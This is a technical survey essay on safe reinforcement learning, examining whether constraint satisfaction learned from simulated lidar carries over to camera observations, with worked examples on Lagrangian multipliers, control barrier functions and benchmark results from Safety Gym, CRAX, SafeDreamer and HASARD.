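# Does learned constraint satisfaction survive changes in what the agent perceives?

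## Constraints, observations and what it means to transfer

Safe reinforcement learning studies agents that learn a task while respecting an explicit limit on harm. In any kind of reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the rule that turns observations into actions) to collect more reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the agent incurs when it breaks a safety rule. Most of this training happens in simulators, where collisions hurt nobody and the program stores the exact position of every object. A robot outside the simulator has only its sensors, often just a camera, so it matters in practice whether a limit learned from one kind of observation still holds under another.

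*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a widely used suite of simulated tasks. In one of them, a robot drives to a series of goal positions across a floor scattered with hazard zones, and incurs a cost whenever it enters one. The robot usually perceives the zones through simulated lidar, a list of distance readings computed from the objects' positions. After enough training, it reaches its goals and mostly avoids the zones. Suppose an engineer then replaces the lidar with a camera. The floor, the zones and the motors are the same, but a hazard that used to be a number at a fixed place in a list is now a patch of coloured pixels that grows as the robot approaches and slides out of the frame as it turns.

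### The constrained Markov decision process

The standard model for such a robot is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). At each time step t the world is in a state sₜ, the agent takes an action aₜ, and two numbers come back, a reward rₜ and a cost cₜ. With π for the policy and E for the average over many episodes, the problem is:

maximise over π: E[ Σₜ rₜ ], subject to E[ Σₜ cₜ ] ≤ d

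Here d is a limit the designer sets beforehand. (Many versions also discount later rewards and costs, which matters little here.) In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed this as the common formalism for the field and released Safety Gym, the forerunner of Safety-Gymnasium. In their experiments, cₜ is 1 on every step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise. An episode lasts 1,000 steps and d is 25, so the robot may spend one step in forty inside a hazard, on average.

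Why not simply subtract a penalty from the reward? Ray and colleagues answer that nobody can tell, before running the algorithm, which size of penalty corresponds to the safety one wants. If it is too small the agent learns to be unsafe, and if it is too large the agent may learn nothing at all. The usual way round this is to let training find the penalty. One forms the Lagrangian

L(π, λ) = E[ Σₜ rₜ ] − λ ( E[ Σₜ cₜ ] − d ), with λ ≥ 0

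and adjusts the policy to raise L while adjusting the multiplier λ to lower it. The multiplier acts as a price, in units of reward, for one unit of cost. Suppose a shortcut through a hazard gains 2 units of reward at the expense of 5 unsafe steps. At λ = 0.3 the shortcut pays, since 2 − 1.5 is positive; at λ = 0.5 it does not. If the robot averages 60 unsafe steps against a limit of 25, λ rises in proportion to the excess of 35, and goes on rising until shortcuts of this sort stop paying. When the average drops below 25, λ falls again. The method is popular, as Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain, because cost adds up over an episode exactly as reward does, so that an ordinary learning algorithm can handle the weighted sum of the two.

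Learned constraint satisfaction works reasonably well when the sensors stay the same. Ray and colleagues compared PPO, a common algorithm for training policies, with PPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to enforce a limit, across the 18 Safety Gym environments that contain hazards. PPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit by only about 3% as much as PPO did, but earned 24% as much reward. Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) trained PPO-Lagrangian under limits of 15, 25 and 35 in *CRAX*, a faster benchmark in the same tradition, and found that it adapted to each. Tightening the limit by ten reduced reward much more than loosening it by ten increased it.

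For transfer, it matters that λ is used only during training. Once training ends, a policy trained this way has no λ, does not track its accumulated cost and does not compare that cost with d. The constraint remains only as a mapping from observations to actions that kept the average cost low on the training observations.

### Average limits and per-step rules

A limit on the average number of unsafe steps per episode only loosely restricts any single episode. A policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode meets a limit of 25, and so does a policy with none in 39 episodes and 1,000 in the fortieth. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) objects that the standard measure treats rare severe events as equal to frequent mild ones, and proposes measuring how many unsafe steps occur in a row.

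The stricter alternative is a rule that must hold at every step. Wachi and colleagues write it as P[ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ ξ ] = 1 for all t, where ξ is the highest cost allowed in any one step. A bound on the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step falls between this rule and the average limit. Wachi and colleagues link this bound to the average limit by noting that the probability never exceeds the expected number of unsafe steps. An expected count of 0.01 therefore guarantees that at most one episode in a hundred contains a violation, while an expected count of 25 guarantees nothing, because no probability exceeds 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refines this link by choosing a cost that makes a cumulative limit sufficient for a probability bound, though the two are still not equivalent. One can always turn a per-step rule into a cumulative limit by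 counting violations and allowing none, as *FISAR* (2020) does. The benchmarks could have done this by setting d to zero, but they usually set it to 25.

When perception gets worse, a policy with an average budget can misread a few scenes and still meet its constraint if it had budget to spare, whereas a policy under a per-step rule cannot misread even one. How much budget is left over depends on the training algorithm. On the CRAX version of the goal task, PPO-Lagrangian used most of its budget of 25, while SAC-Lagrangian, which learns from a store of past experience, settled at 5.4. Both count as safe in the results table, but SAC-Lagrangian has much more room for perceptual error.

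### True state, observation and privileged information

A simulator computes the cost from the true state. On the goal task in CRAX, a round hazard zone that the robot can drive through adds a cost proportional to max(0, 1 − x/R), where x is the robot's exact distance from the centre of the zone and R is the zone's radius. This cost is zero outside the zone and half its maximum halfway to the centre. Because the calculation uses no sensor readings, replacing the lidar with a camera or repainting the floor changes the policy's input but not the cost of the same movements. Safety Gym also returns the cost separately from the observation.

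Hogewind, Simão and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning From Pixels Using a Stochastic Latent Representation*, model this as a constrained *partially observable* Markov decision process. Cost is a function c(sₜ, aₜ) of the state and action, but the agent receives only an observation that carries part of the state's information. The best policy then depends on the whole history of observations and actions, because an earlier frame may show something that the present one omits. Their method compresses this history into an internal state and uses it to train a safety critic, a network that estimates how much cost will follow from an action. The cost estimate therefore also depends on what the sensors delivered. During training, the simulator's true cost corrects the critic at every update, but that correction stops once the robot leaves the simulator. If two situations produce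 identical histories, one with a hazard ahead and one without, the critic has to give both the same estimate, which is at best the average of their costs.

Privileged information is information that is available in training but not in deployment. *PIGDreamer* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains that it exists because a laboratory can fit more sensors than the finished product will have, and because a simulator holds the complete state. The simulated cost is privileged in this sense. *PIGDreamer* also gives the critics the true state during training, while the policy chooses actions from ordinary observations throughout.

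Huang and colleagues also conclude from their theory that agents without privileged information underestimate future risk. I would treat this conclusion with caution because its derivation compares the best values attainable with and without access to the state, then applies the result for reward, which the agent maximises, to cost, which it does not. For a fixed policy, a critic that averages correctly over the states consistent with its observations gives the right expected cost. The better argument for privileged critics is that correct averaging is hard to learn.

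Privileged information can also enter through a teacher, which is a policy trained with that information. A second policy, the student, learns to imitate the teacher from ordinary sensors, in a process called distillation. In its simplest form, the student minimises the average of ‖student(oₜ) − teacher(sₜ)‖², the squared difference between the action it chooses from the observation oₜ and the action the teacher chose from the state sₜ.

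### Safety filters and the wall

One can add a safety filter to a policy instead of training the policy itself to be safe. The filter passes the agent's proposed action if it looks safe and otherwise replaces it. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) divides such a filter into a monitor that judges the proposed action, a fallback policy that can keep the system safe, and a scheme for intervening. Some filters switch to the fallback only at the edge of the safe region, while others choose, at every moment, the safe action closest to the proposed one.

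Filters of the latter sort often rely on a control barrier function (CBF). This is a function h of the state that is positive in safe states and zero at their boundary, and for which some available action always satisfies

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Deep inside the safe region h may fall quickly, near the boundary only slowly, and at the boundary not at all. A system that starts safe and always obeys the condition stays safe at every later moment. That makes the CBF a tool for per-step rules, and Wachi and colleagues place it there.

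Take a robot that approaches a wall at a speed v which it can set directly, and which must keep at least 0.5 m away. With D for the distance to the wall, let h = D − 0.5 m. The distance shrinks at the speed of approach, so dh/dt = −v. Choose the linear form α(h) = a·h, as *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) does for its filter, and the condition becomes

v ≤ a (D − 0.5 m)

With a = 1 per second and D = 2 m, the robot may drive at up to 1.5 m/s. The filter leaves the policy's proposed speed unchanged if it is 1 m/s, but cuts a proposed 2 m/s to 1.5 m/s. At D = 1 m the limit is 0.5 m/s, and at D = 0.5 m it is zero. A robot that starts 2 m from the wall and always drives at the limit will be about 1.05 m away after one second, and will keep slowing as it approaches the half-metre line without crossing it. A heavier vehicle with weak brakes would need an h that also depends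 on its speed, because it needs more room to stop when it is moving faster.

Every step of this reasoning uses the true D, but a robot with a camera has to obtain D from an image or do without it.

### Three questions about transfer

The word "transfer" can stand for three questions here, and an answer to one of them does not settle the others.

Tomilin and colleagues test whether an agent can learn the constraint afresh from new observations. They train the same algorithms separately on lists of readings and on camera images of 64 by 64 pixels. They transfer nothing from one policy to the other, and the simulator supplies the true cost in both cases. If the image-trained agent stays within its limit, the images must contain enough information and the algorithm must be able to extract it. If it fails, the result alone doesn't show which of the two was lacking.

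In *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues (2026) distil a teacher, a control barrier function (CBF) filter that uses exact readings, into a student network that works from camera frames. They state that the problem is well posed only if the teacher's decisions can be inferred from the images. If the teacher brakes for a pedestrian who is out of shot, the training data may pair one image of an empty corridor with the instruction to brake and another with the instruction to drive on. The student then minimises its squared error by braking a little in both cases.

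Does a frozen policy, one whose weights no longer change, stay within its cost limit d when its observations change? The states, physical hazards and cost function are the same as in training, and only the mapping from states to observations differs. To test this, we run the old policy under the new observations and check whether its average cost is still at most d. Of the three questions, only this one is about whether constraint satisfaction survives, since in the other two the agent can learn again.

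Much of what the literature calls safe transfer leaves the agent's sensors unchanged. Ray and colleagues recommend studying two transfer problems, one in which the safety requirements change and one in which the task changes, both with the same sensors. They also conjecture that a cost function such as "do not physically strike a human" carries over well from task to task. That is plausible, but the cost function only defines harm, and a robot with the right definition can still fail to recognise the human in the image. In CRAX, "safety transfer" means starting a constrained algorithm from the weights of an unconstrained policy, again with the same sensors.

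Separating the questions also helps to find the remedy for a failure. If a hazard is behind the robot and outside the camera's view, more training images of the same kind will not supply the missing information, but a memory of earlier frames or a second camera might. If the hazard is in full view but has a colour that was absent from the training images, the camera image contains the necessary information in an unfamiliar form, so more varied training images may well be enough.

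A change from lidar to camera can never be a pure test of a frozen policy, because the two inputs differ in size. The simplest robot in CRAX receives an observation of 62 numbers, while a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288. A network built for 62 inputs cannot accept the image. Switching to a camera therefore requires retraining a network on images, distilling the old policy into a student, or adding a perception module that estimates the old readings from the image. Only the perception module leaves the old policy untouched, but its estimates have errors, so the frozen policy still receives shifted input.

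## What simulated lidar reveals and what a camera leaves out

A perception module for an old lidar policy has to estimate from an image the same values the simulator used to supply. Those values include information that a real distance sensor could not measure, because the simulator computes them from its own record of every object's position.

### How the simulator computes a reading

Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium call this default sensor pseudo-lidar. Safety-Gymnasium's *BaseTask*, the reference page for the code that all its tasks share, lists the settings: 16 directions, or bins, which together cover the full circle around the robot, and a range of 3 metres. OmniSafe (2023), a library of safe-learning algorithms, contains a complete version of the calculation. For each hazard, the program subtracts the robot's position from the hazard's position and rotates the result to match the robot's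 heading. This gives a distance D and an angle. The angle selects a bin, 22.5 degrees wide, and the distance becomes a measure of closeness:

closeness = max(0, 3 − D) / 3

The value is 1 at the robot's own position and 0 at 3 metres or more. An empty bin also reads 0. If several hazards lie in the same bin, the program keeps only the nearest. (A second documentation page, Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects*, prints the formula as distance divided by range, which would reverse the scale. The code and the reference page agree on closeness.)

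The sixteen bins can encode a hazard's angle more finely than their width because the program also writes a share of each reading into the two neighbouring bins, with the larger share going to the neighbour closer to the hazard. For example, a hazard 0.9 m away and 30 degrees to the left of straight ahead falls in the second bin, which covers 22.5 to 45 degrees, and that bin reads 0.7. Because the hazard lies one third of the way across the bin, the third bin receives a third of 0.7, about 0.23, and the first bin receives two thirds, about 0.47. A network can recover the exact distance and angle from these three numbers, provided that no other hazard is close enough to overwrite one of them.

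The constraint is even easier to read from this input. In OmniSafe's version of the task, the robot incurs a cost of 1 when it is within 0.2 m of the centre of any hazard. At that distance the closeness is 2.8/3, or about 0.933, so the robot is inside a hazard exactly when the largest of the 16 hazard numbers is at least that value. A policy trained on this input therefore has to learn almost nothing about recognising hazards, though it still has to learn how to steer.

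Each type of object has its own list of numbers. In Safety-Gymnasium's first goal task with hazards, the robot receives 16 numbers each for the goal, the hazards and the vases (fragile objects it can knock over), along with readings of its own motion. An object can hide only objects of its own type. If a pillar stands 1 m ahead and a hazard lies directly behind it, 2 m ahead of the robot, the pillar list reads 0.67 and the hazard list still reads 0.33.

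Both benchmarks also offer a "natural" lidar, which sends out one ray per direction and records the first surface it hits. In *engine.py*, the file that builds Safety Gym's environments, even these rays can hit only one group of objects at a time, so a ray meant to detect hazards still passes through a pillar. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, tasks become significantly more difficult with this sensor.

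### Laser scanners and cameras

A real laser scanner returns a cloud of unlabeled points in space. Self-driving cars typically try to match this cloud to a library of three-dimensional shapes (Carnegie Mellon University, 2020). A nearby object also hides whatever is behind it, regardless of type.

In the simulator, a 0 in the hazard list guarantees that no hazard is centred in that direction within 3 metres, but a real lidar can receive no echo even when an obstacle is there. Foster, Sun and colleagues (2013), in *VisAGGE*, point out that glass and other mirror-like surfaces are invisible to lidar at most angles, and that standard mapping methods lose them as noise. A policy that has learned to treat 0 as free floor could drive straight at a glass door.

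The benchmark's hazard zones would pose the opposite problem to a pillar, because a real camera would detect them better than a real lidar scanner. *engine.py* draws each zone as a transparent blue disc 2 cm thick. A scanner mounted above that height would send its beams over the disc and miss it, but a camera would show the disc's colour.

A camera does not give distance as a number, so the program or network has to work it out from how large an object looks. With a forward camera of 64 by 64 pixels and a 90-degree field of view, for example, an object of width w at distance D covers about 32·w/D pixels. A pillar 0.4 m wide therefore covers 6.4 pixels at 2 m, and an error of up to one pixel in either direction puts it anywhere from 1.7 to 2.4 m away. In the previous section's wall example, where the speed limit was the distance minus half a metre, a one-pixel error changes the limit from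 1.5 m/s to about 1.2 or 1.9 m/s.

Speed is even harder to estimate from pictures. If the robot approaches the pillar at 1 m/s and takes ten pictures a second, the pillar grows from 6.4 to 6.7 pixels between pictures. This only slightly changes the shade at the pillar's edges, so a reliable estimate needs several pictures. A single list of simulated lidar readings does not contain a moving obstacle's speed either, but subtracting two successive lists gives it.

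With a camera, the agent has to infer an object's type from its colour and shape. In *engine.py* hazards are blue, pillars a paler blue, moving obstacles purple and vases cyan, and according to a comment in the file, these colours matter when training from pixels. Ji and colleagues later built more realistic scenes for Safety-Gymnasium and added an option that gives each pixel a depth as well as a colour. Depth makes distance much easier to estimate, but it doesn't label the objects or widen the view.

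A 90-degree view covers four of the 16 lidar directions, so the other twelve are missing from the image altogether.

| | Simulated lidar (default) | Real laser scanner | Forward camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | One number, to the object's centre, up to 3 m | Measured to the nearest surface | Inferred from apparent size and position |
| Type of object | Separate list for each type | Inferred from the shape of the point cloud | Inferred from colour and shape |
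| Flat hazard zone | Visible | Invisible if the beams pass above it | Visible |
| Hazard behind a pillar | Visible | Hidden | Hidden |
| Object behind the robot | Visible | Visible if the scanner covers the full circle | Outside the picture |

A camera can sometimes show more than the simulated lidar. If two hazard discs lie one behind the other on the floor, the lidar keeps only the nearer one, while a camera looking down from slightly above may show both.

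### How researchers altered the inputs

Simulated lidar also leaves out a vase's orientation, which can affect the cost. A vase in Safety Gym is a box 0.2 m wide, which the program turns to a random angle at the start of each episode. Seen from above, its sides are 0.10 m from its centre and its corners are 0.14 m away. The default lidar gives only the position of the centre. A robot that passes very close can therefore receive identical readings in two episodes but touch a corner in one and miss the flat side in the other.

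A policy can make a few such contacts and stay within the usual limit of 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Safety Editor Policy*, Yu, Xu and Zhang (2022) wanted a limit fifty times stricter, one violation in 2,000 steps. Their method uses two networks, one that proposes an action to gain reward and another that edits it for safety. They replaced the default sensor with a natural lidar, which follows the surfaces of objects, and raised the number of directions from 16 to 64. Each type of object still had its own list of readings, and the full observation grew to 204 to 280 numbers, depending on the robot and the task.

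With 16 lidar rays, neighbouring rays are 0.39 m apart at 1 m from the agent, so a vase can fit between them undetected. With 64 rays, the gap is just under 0.10 m, and about two rays hit the vase.

Yu, Xu and Zhang state that they found the shape information necessary for the strict limit. Their experiments compare algorithms, not the two lidars under that limit, so the claim rests on their experience of building the tasks, though the geometry of the vase makes it plausible. They also ran their method on one original task with the default lidar and the usual limit, and it satisfied the constraint easily. Whether a sensor provides enough information therefore depends on how strict the limit is.

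Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, kept the lidar unchanged and computed new quantities from its readings. Their constraint must hold at every future step, so the robot needs to know both its distance from an obstacle and how fast it is approaching. They therefore used the lidar and the robot's speedometer to approximate the distance and relative speed of obstacles, and used the closest obstacle when there were several.

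For a stationary obstacle, distance and closing speed take very little arithmetic to compute. The reading of 0.7 in the earlier example gives a distance of 0.9 m. If the robot drives straight ahead at 1 m/s and the hazard is 30 degrees to the left, the robot closes in on it at 1 × cos 30°, or about 0.87 m/s. The obstacles in these experiments were hazard zones and pillars, none of which move, so the speedometer only had to supply the robot's own speed. The paper describes lidar as a high-dimensional input, with observations of 76 to 112 numbers, but getting the same two quantities from a camera would mean extracting them from 12,288 numbers.

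### The price of a hidden hazard

In a small example, a robot has no information about which of two paths contains a hazard, and each is equally likely to. Taking either path earns a reward of 10, and waiting earns 0. Hitting the hazard incurs a cost of 1, and the limit on expected cost is 0.1.

A robot that sees the hazard takes the other path every time. It earns 10 at zero cost.

A robot that cannot see the hazard receives the same observation in both cases. Whatever algorithm trained it, its policy comes down to two probabilities, l for going left and r for going right, and it waits the rest of the time. Then

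expected cost = ½·l + ½·r

expected reward = 10·(l + r) = 20 × expected cost

With a cost limit of 0.1, the robot can earn a reward of at most 2, by passing 20% of the time. It cannot raise that maximum with a larger network, more training or a better way of setting the penalty, or by copying a teacher that sees the hazard. It can either pass more often and break the limit, or wait and earn less reward than it could if it saw the hazard.

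Partial information lies in between, and it is much more useful if the detector signals when it sees nothing. Suppose a detector names the wrong side in 25% of cases, with no sign of doubt. The robot may then pass 40% of the time and earns 4. Now suppose the detector is always right in half the cases and reports that it sees nothing in the other half. If the robot guessed the side in that second half, it would again be wrong 25% of the time overall. It can instead always pass when it sees the hazard and pass 40% of the time when it does not, which keeps the expected cost at 0.1 and earns 7.

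If the limit is zero, the first detector is worthless, because every pass carries some risk. The second still earns 5.

Sometimes the blind robot can get the missing information by turning to look. If turning reduces its reward by 1 unit, it can look, pass safely and receive 9. It still loses some reward, but much less. In other cases, the information has no value because it would not change the robot's action. A stationary hazard behind the robot is irrelevant while the robot drives forward, but it matters if the robot reverses or the hazard can move.

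### Absent or hard to extract

Information about a hazard is absent when two situations give the robot the same history of observations but differ in which actions are safe. It is present but hard to extract when the histories differ and the policy has not learned to use the difference. In the example with two paths, the hazard might be visible in the image while the network still fails to tell left from right. That robot would earn 2, the same as a blind one, but could earn 10 with better training.

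Two sets of results show how much can depend on what a method extracts from its observations. Yu, Xu and Zhang gave every algorithm the same 64-direction lidar. PPO-Lagrangian missed the strict limit on all their tasks, but their own method got down to one violation in 2,000 steps on some of them, so the sensor cannot explain PPO-Lagrangian's failure on those tasks. *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) used cameras and trained a world model, a network that compresses observations into an internal state and predicts what follows. Part of the training was to reconstruct the observation from that state. Both this reconstruction task and the size of the internal state greatly affected how far the method could reduce cost, although neither changes what the camera records.

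By contrast, the default lidar doesn't measure the angle of a vase, so no learner can read it directly from the sensor. Even a long history of readings helps only indirectly, for instance if the robot has already bumped into that vase.

A policy with memory can avoid some hazards that have left the camera's view. In the goal task, hazards stay where they are during an episode, even when a new goal appears, so the policy needs to remember a hazard's position and keep track of its own movement. This is hard to learn but possible. For a moving obstacle, past images only narrow down where it is now. Safety Gym's moving obstacles travel in circles with a radius of 0.3 m, so one that has left the view is at most 0.6 m from where the robot last saw it. A robot that cannot work out where on the circle the obstacle is can still take a detour around the whole circle.

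## Training the same safe learner from lidar and from pixels

In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues trained the same algorithms separately from lidar and from camera images. Their agents started from random weights, as did nearly all the other camera-driven agents in this literature. The results therefore show how well agents can learn a constraint from each kind of observation, but not whether a constraint learned from lidar survives a switch to a camera.

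### Lidar, a robot-mounted camera and an external camera

The comparison covers four algorithms. PPO ignores cost, so its reward shows roughly how much is available without a constraint. PPO-Lagrangian adjusts the multiplier λ described earlier. P3O penalizes excess cost and increases the penalty whenever the agent breaks the limit. FOCOPS restricts how far each update can move the policy and searches for higher reward within the cost limit.

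Each algorithm trained on three kinds of observation: a vector of lidar readings, compass readings and the robot's own motion; images from a camera mounted on the robot; and images from an external camera. The external camera follows the robot from above at an angle in Point Goal and hangs over the arena in Point Circle. Each camera provides one 64 by 64 pixel colour image per step. Each setting had ten runs of 500 million steps, with a cost limit of 25 per episode.

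Point Goal is the familiar task of driving to goals between hazards. In Point Push, the robot has to push a block into the goal area, and in Point Circle it earns reward for driving round a circle but incurs a cost whenever it leaves the permitted area. From vectors, the algorithms reached these results at the easiest level (reward first, then cost):

| | Point Goal | Point Push | Point Circle |
|---|---|---|---|
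| PPO | 36.6 / 100.4 | 64.5 / 227.7 | 127.0 / 45.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 34.3 / 24.9 | 26.6 / 17.6 | 89.9 / 25.3 |
| P3O | 33.6 / 25.2 | 47.7 / 26.7 | 96.7 / 29.0 |
| FOCOPS | 37.2 / 25.1 | 64.3 / 24.4 | 88.7 / 32.5 |

Even with exact readings, only three of the nine constrained results are below 25. Three more exceed it by 0.3 or less, but FOCOPS exceeds it by 7.5 on Point Circle.

Tomilin and colleagues report the camera results only in plots, which show that every method, including PPO, earned less reward with the robot-mounted camera than with vector observations, and even less with the external camera. No method learned to push the block using the external camera. With camera input, results also varied more across the ten runs, and the constrained methods had more trouble staying within the cost limit, especially with the external camera.

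The loss of reward is hard to interpret because reward depends heavily on training settings. One PPO setting, for example, limits how much a single update can change the policy. With vector input, lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Point Push from 25.3 to 81.2, while cost only moved from 24.6 to 24.9. Some of the reward gap between lidar and camera could therefore come from settings that suit one input better than the other. The higher costs are harder to explain this way, since cost barely responded to most settings in the vector experiments. It might respond more with images, which those experiments did not include.

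Poor perception alone also cannot explain the higher costs. On the goal task, an agent that sees badly can still stay within the cost limit by waiting, like the robot facing two paths, and a rising λ should eventually push it to wait. If it still exceeds the limit, training has failed to find a cautious enough policy.

In Point Goal, results were worse with the external camera than with a forward camera, even though the external camera can show hazards behind the robot that a forward camera misses. The main obstacle is therefore probably the difficulty of extracting information from the image, rather than a lack of information. The network has to judge small distances between the robot and the hazards in a coarse picture where everything looks small.

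### Five tasks that even PPO could not learn

No method learned a meaningful policy from pixels on the other five of CRAX's eight tasks. In these tasks, a two-jointed arm reaches for a target, a two-legged robot steps around hazard zones, a humanoid keeps to a speed limit or crouches under a low ceiling, and a six-legged robot walks with some of its feet off the ground.

PPO, which has no constraint to satisfy, also failed on these tasks, so its failure must come from the difficulty of learning them from images. A constrained algorithm faces the same difficulty and must also control its cost, so its failure here is not evidence of a difficulty specific to safety.

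A single still image is a particularly poor input for walking because it doesn't show motion. The humanoid's vector observation has 376 numbers, including its joint velocities, but an image of it leaning forward looks the same whether it is falling or getting up. One of the constraints is a speed limit of 1.41 m/s, and a still image doesn't show speed either. Some of the information these tasks require is probably missing from the image, so a larger network would not supply it, though several successive frames might.

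Low cost would mean little if the agent had not learned the task. Even when learning from vectors, FOCOPS kept its cost down to 1.6 on the easiest version of the six-legged task by hardly walking, and its reward was 0.4, compared with 16.8 for PPO.

### Methods that learn a compact state

CRAX included no methods that use a world model, although several groups had already used such models in 2022 and 2023 to learn constraints from cameras in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium. Their methods all estimate cost from the model's compressed internal state, often called a latent state, instead of from raw pixels.

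In Safe SLAC, Hogewind and colleagues train the latent state z by minimising a sum of four terms:

loss = image error + reward error + cost error + surprise

The first three terms measure the error in predicting the next image, reward and cost from z. The surprise term measures how far the state the model predicts before receiving an image differs from the state it infers afterwards. The cost term matters because a small hazard contributes little to the image error. A hazard of 6 by 6 pixels takes up less than 1% of a 64 by 64 image, so a model could reconstruct the image quite well while leaving the hazard out. Training the model to predict cost encourages it to keep the hazard in z.

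Hogewind and colleagues found that setting λ from the safety critic's estimates of future cost prevented the agent from learning safe policies, because the estimates were too biased. They instead adjusted λ using the true cost of each training episode. The method therefore learned to evaluate individual actions from images, but it still needed cost data from the simulator to measure the policy's overall safety.

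In *Constrained Policy Optimization via Bayesian World Models* (As, Usmanova and colleagues, 2022), LAMBDA deals with model error by drawing a set of plausible world models, simulating the same policy in each, and taking the highest estimated cost. Suppose five models predict episode costs of 14, 18, 20, 22 and 27. Their average, 20.2, is within a limit of 25, but LAMBDA uses the 27 and makes the policy more cautious. It also takes the highest estimate for reward, so that the agent keeps exploring.

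Both groups used six Safety Gym tasks and 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera mounted on the robot. According to As and colleagues, LAMBDA met the constraint on all six tasks. Safe SLAC met it on nearly all of them but slightly exceeded the limit on a task with a four-legged robot. Adjusting λ faster improved safety on that task but lowered reward.

Both methods were weakest at pushing a box, where they stayed safe but earned little reward. Older algorithms with sensor readings earned much more. Hogewind and colleagues attribute this to the box blocking the camera's view while the robot pushes it. Simulated lidar can still detect hazards on the other side. The comparison also involves different algorithms, but the explanation fits the geometry of the task, and the camera seems to lack information here that the lidar supplies.

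### SafeDreamer with two kinds of input

SafeDreamer, by Huang and colleagues, adds planning. At each step, one version of it samples hundreds of short action sequences, simulates them in the world model and estimates the cost of a whole episode from each:

estimated episode cost = (predicted cost over 15 steps ÷ 15) × 1,000

If enough sequences fall below the limit, the planner favours those with the most reward. Otherwise it favours those with the least cost. Another version uses the simulated experience to train a policy with a Lagrangian method, so it does not have to plan while the robot moves.

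The cost limit for camera input is 2, far below the usual 25. At that limit, the predicted cost of a 15-step plan must stay under 0.03, so even a 3% chance of touching a hazard for one step is too much. The limit is above zero because a learned cost model rarely outputs exactly zero. If the model predicts 0.001 per step for an empty floor, the formula gives an episode cost of 1, and a limit of zero would rule out every plan.

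After 2 million steps on five camera tasks, the version of SafeDreamer with a trained policy earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, with 94.3% lower cost. On an image-based racing track, it earned a reward of 25.3 with a cost of 0.43, compared with 32.2 and 56.36 for DreamerV3, the unconstrained method on which SafeDreamer builds.

Two tasks, Point Goal and the same task with a car-like robot, have results from both vectors and images. The authors report nearly zero cost with both, and show the comparisons as learning curves, without a table of final rewards and costs. The setups differed in more than the sensor, so this is not a controlled comparison. With vectors, the method calculated cost from the reconstructed readings and had a cost limit of zero, while with images it used a learned cost model and had a limit of 2. The authors had also changed the vector readings to make them easier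 to model, and the camera agent received both front and rear views. The results do show that an agent using cameras can learn to keep its cost very low on these tasks.

When Huang and colleagues removed the reconstruction task described earlier from training on Point Goal, reward rose more slowly and cost did not fall at all. The agent could apparently learn from the task reward without a detailed picture of the scene, but needed one to learn to reduce cost. Unsafe steps are rare, so the cost signal alone gives the model few examples of hazards. Giving those steps more weight in training also helped to reduce cost.

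### A barrier in the latent state

The methods above limit an average. Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *State-Wise Safe Reinforcement Learning with Pixel Observations*, aimed for a rule closer to the control barrier functions of the first section. They trained a function B that should be positive for safe latent states and negative for unsafe ones, together with a policy that satisfies

B(next) − B(now) + α·B(next) > 0

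where "next" is the expected next state. (α can be a more general function, but a constant shows the idea.) Rearranged, the condition is B(next) > B(now) / (1 + α). With α = 0.5 and B(now) = 0.6, the next value must be above 0.4, so the robot can approach the edge of the safe region in ever smaller steps. If it has already entered an unsafe state with B(now) = −0.6, the next value must be above −0.4, which pushes it back towards safety.

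In Safety Gym, the method caused fewer violations during training and reduced safety cost faster than earlier methods, with competitive reward. But the barrier depends on a learned predictor to identify unsafe latent states, and Zhan and colleagues acknowledge that partial observability rules out a formal guarantee.

Later work on constrained world models includes PIGDreamer, by Huang and colleagues, and *SafeDojo* (2026). *SafeDojo* applies the approach to vision-language-action models, which are large pretrained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot actions. It improves the model using imagined trajectories that carry both rewards and costs, and counts a trajectory as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without a collision cost.

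### Safety from a camera in Doom

Agents can also learn constraints from images without a world model. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents six tasks built in the engine of the video game Doom, where the agent has only a first-person view. The tasks include collecting items without stepping on lava and climbing down into a cave without falling. The algorithms are variants of PPO, as in most of CRAX, and are also trained for 500 million steps, but their networks have a recurrent layer that carries information from one image to the next.

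PPO-PID was the most reliable method. It is a version of PPO-Lagrangian that adjusts λ with the kind of controller used in thermostats and cruise control. On the easiest level of the lava task, PPO earned a reward of 51.6 with a cost of 172.9, while PPO-PID earned 45.2 with a cost of 50.5. On a task with harmful items to avoid, PPO-PID reduced cost from 52.4 to 4.9 and reward from 50.8 to 38.2. The authors conclude that PPO-PID met the constraints consistently. PPO-Lagrangian fluctuated around the limits but stayed close to them, and P3O exceeded them on several tasks.

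They also simplified what the agent sees in two experiments. The first replaced the textured image with one in which every type of object had its own fixed colour, which gives the agent labels much as simulated lidar does. PPO-PID's reward rose by 21% at similar cost. A constrained algorithm behaves this way when its limit is binding, because λ holds cost near the limit and better perception raises reward instead. The second experiment added the exact distance of every pixel, and reward on the cave task rose by 34%. That agent was unconstrained PPO, so the result shows that depth is hard to learn from colour images but doesn't test whether an agent keeps to a limit.

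Comparing the agents with a human player is another way to check whether the images contain enough information. On the easiest level of a weapon-carrying task, the human earned a reward of 18.6 with a cost of 42.8, and PPO-PID earned 9.0 with a cost of 49.8. The human had more actions available and used better strategies, so perception accounts for only part of the difference. On the harder levels of the task with harmful items, the lights go out periodically, and the agent can find night-vision goggles that restore its view. No algorithm learned to look for them consistently, so the agents often lacked information they could have obtained.

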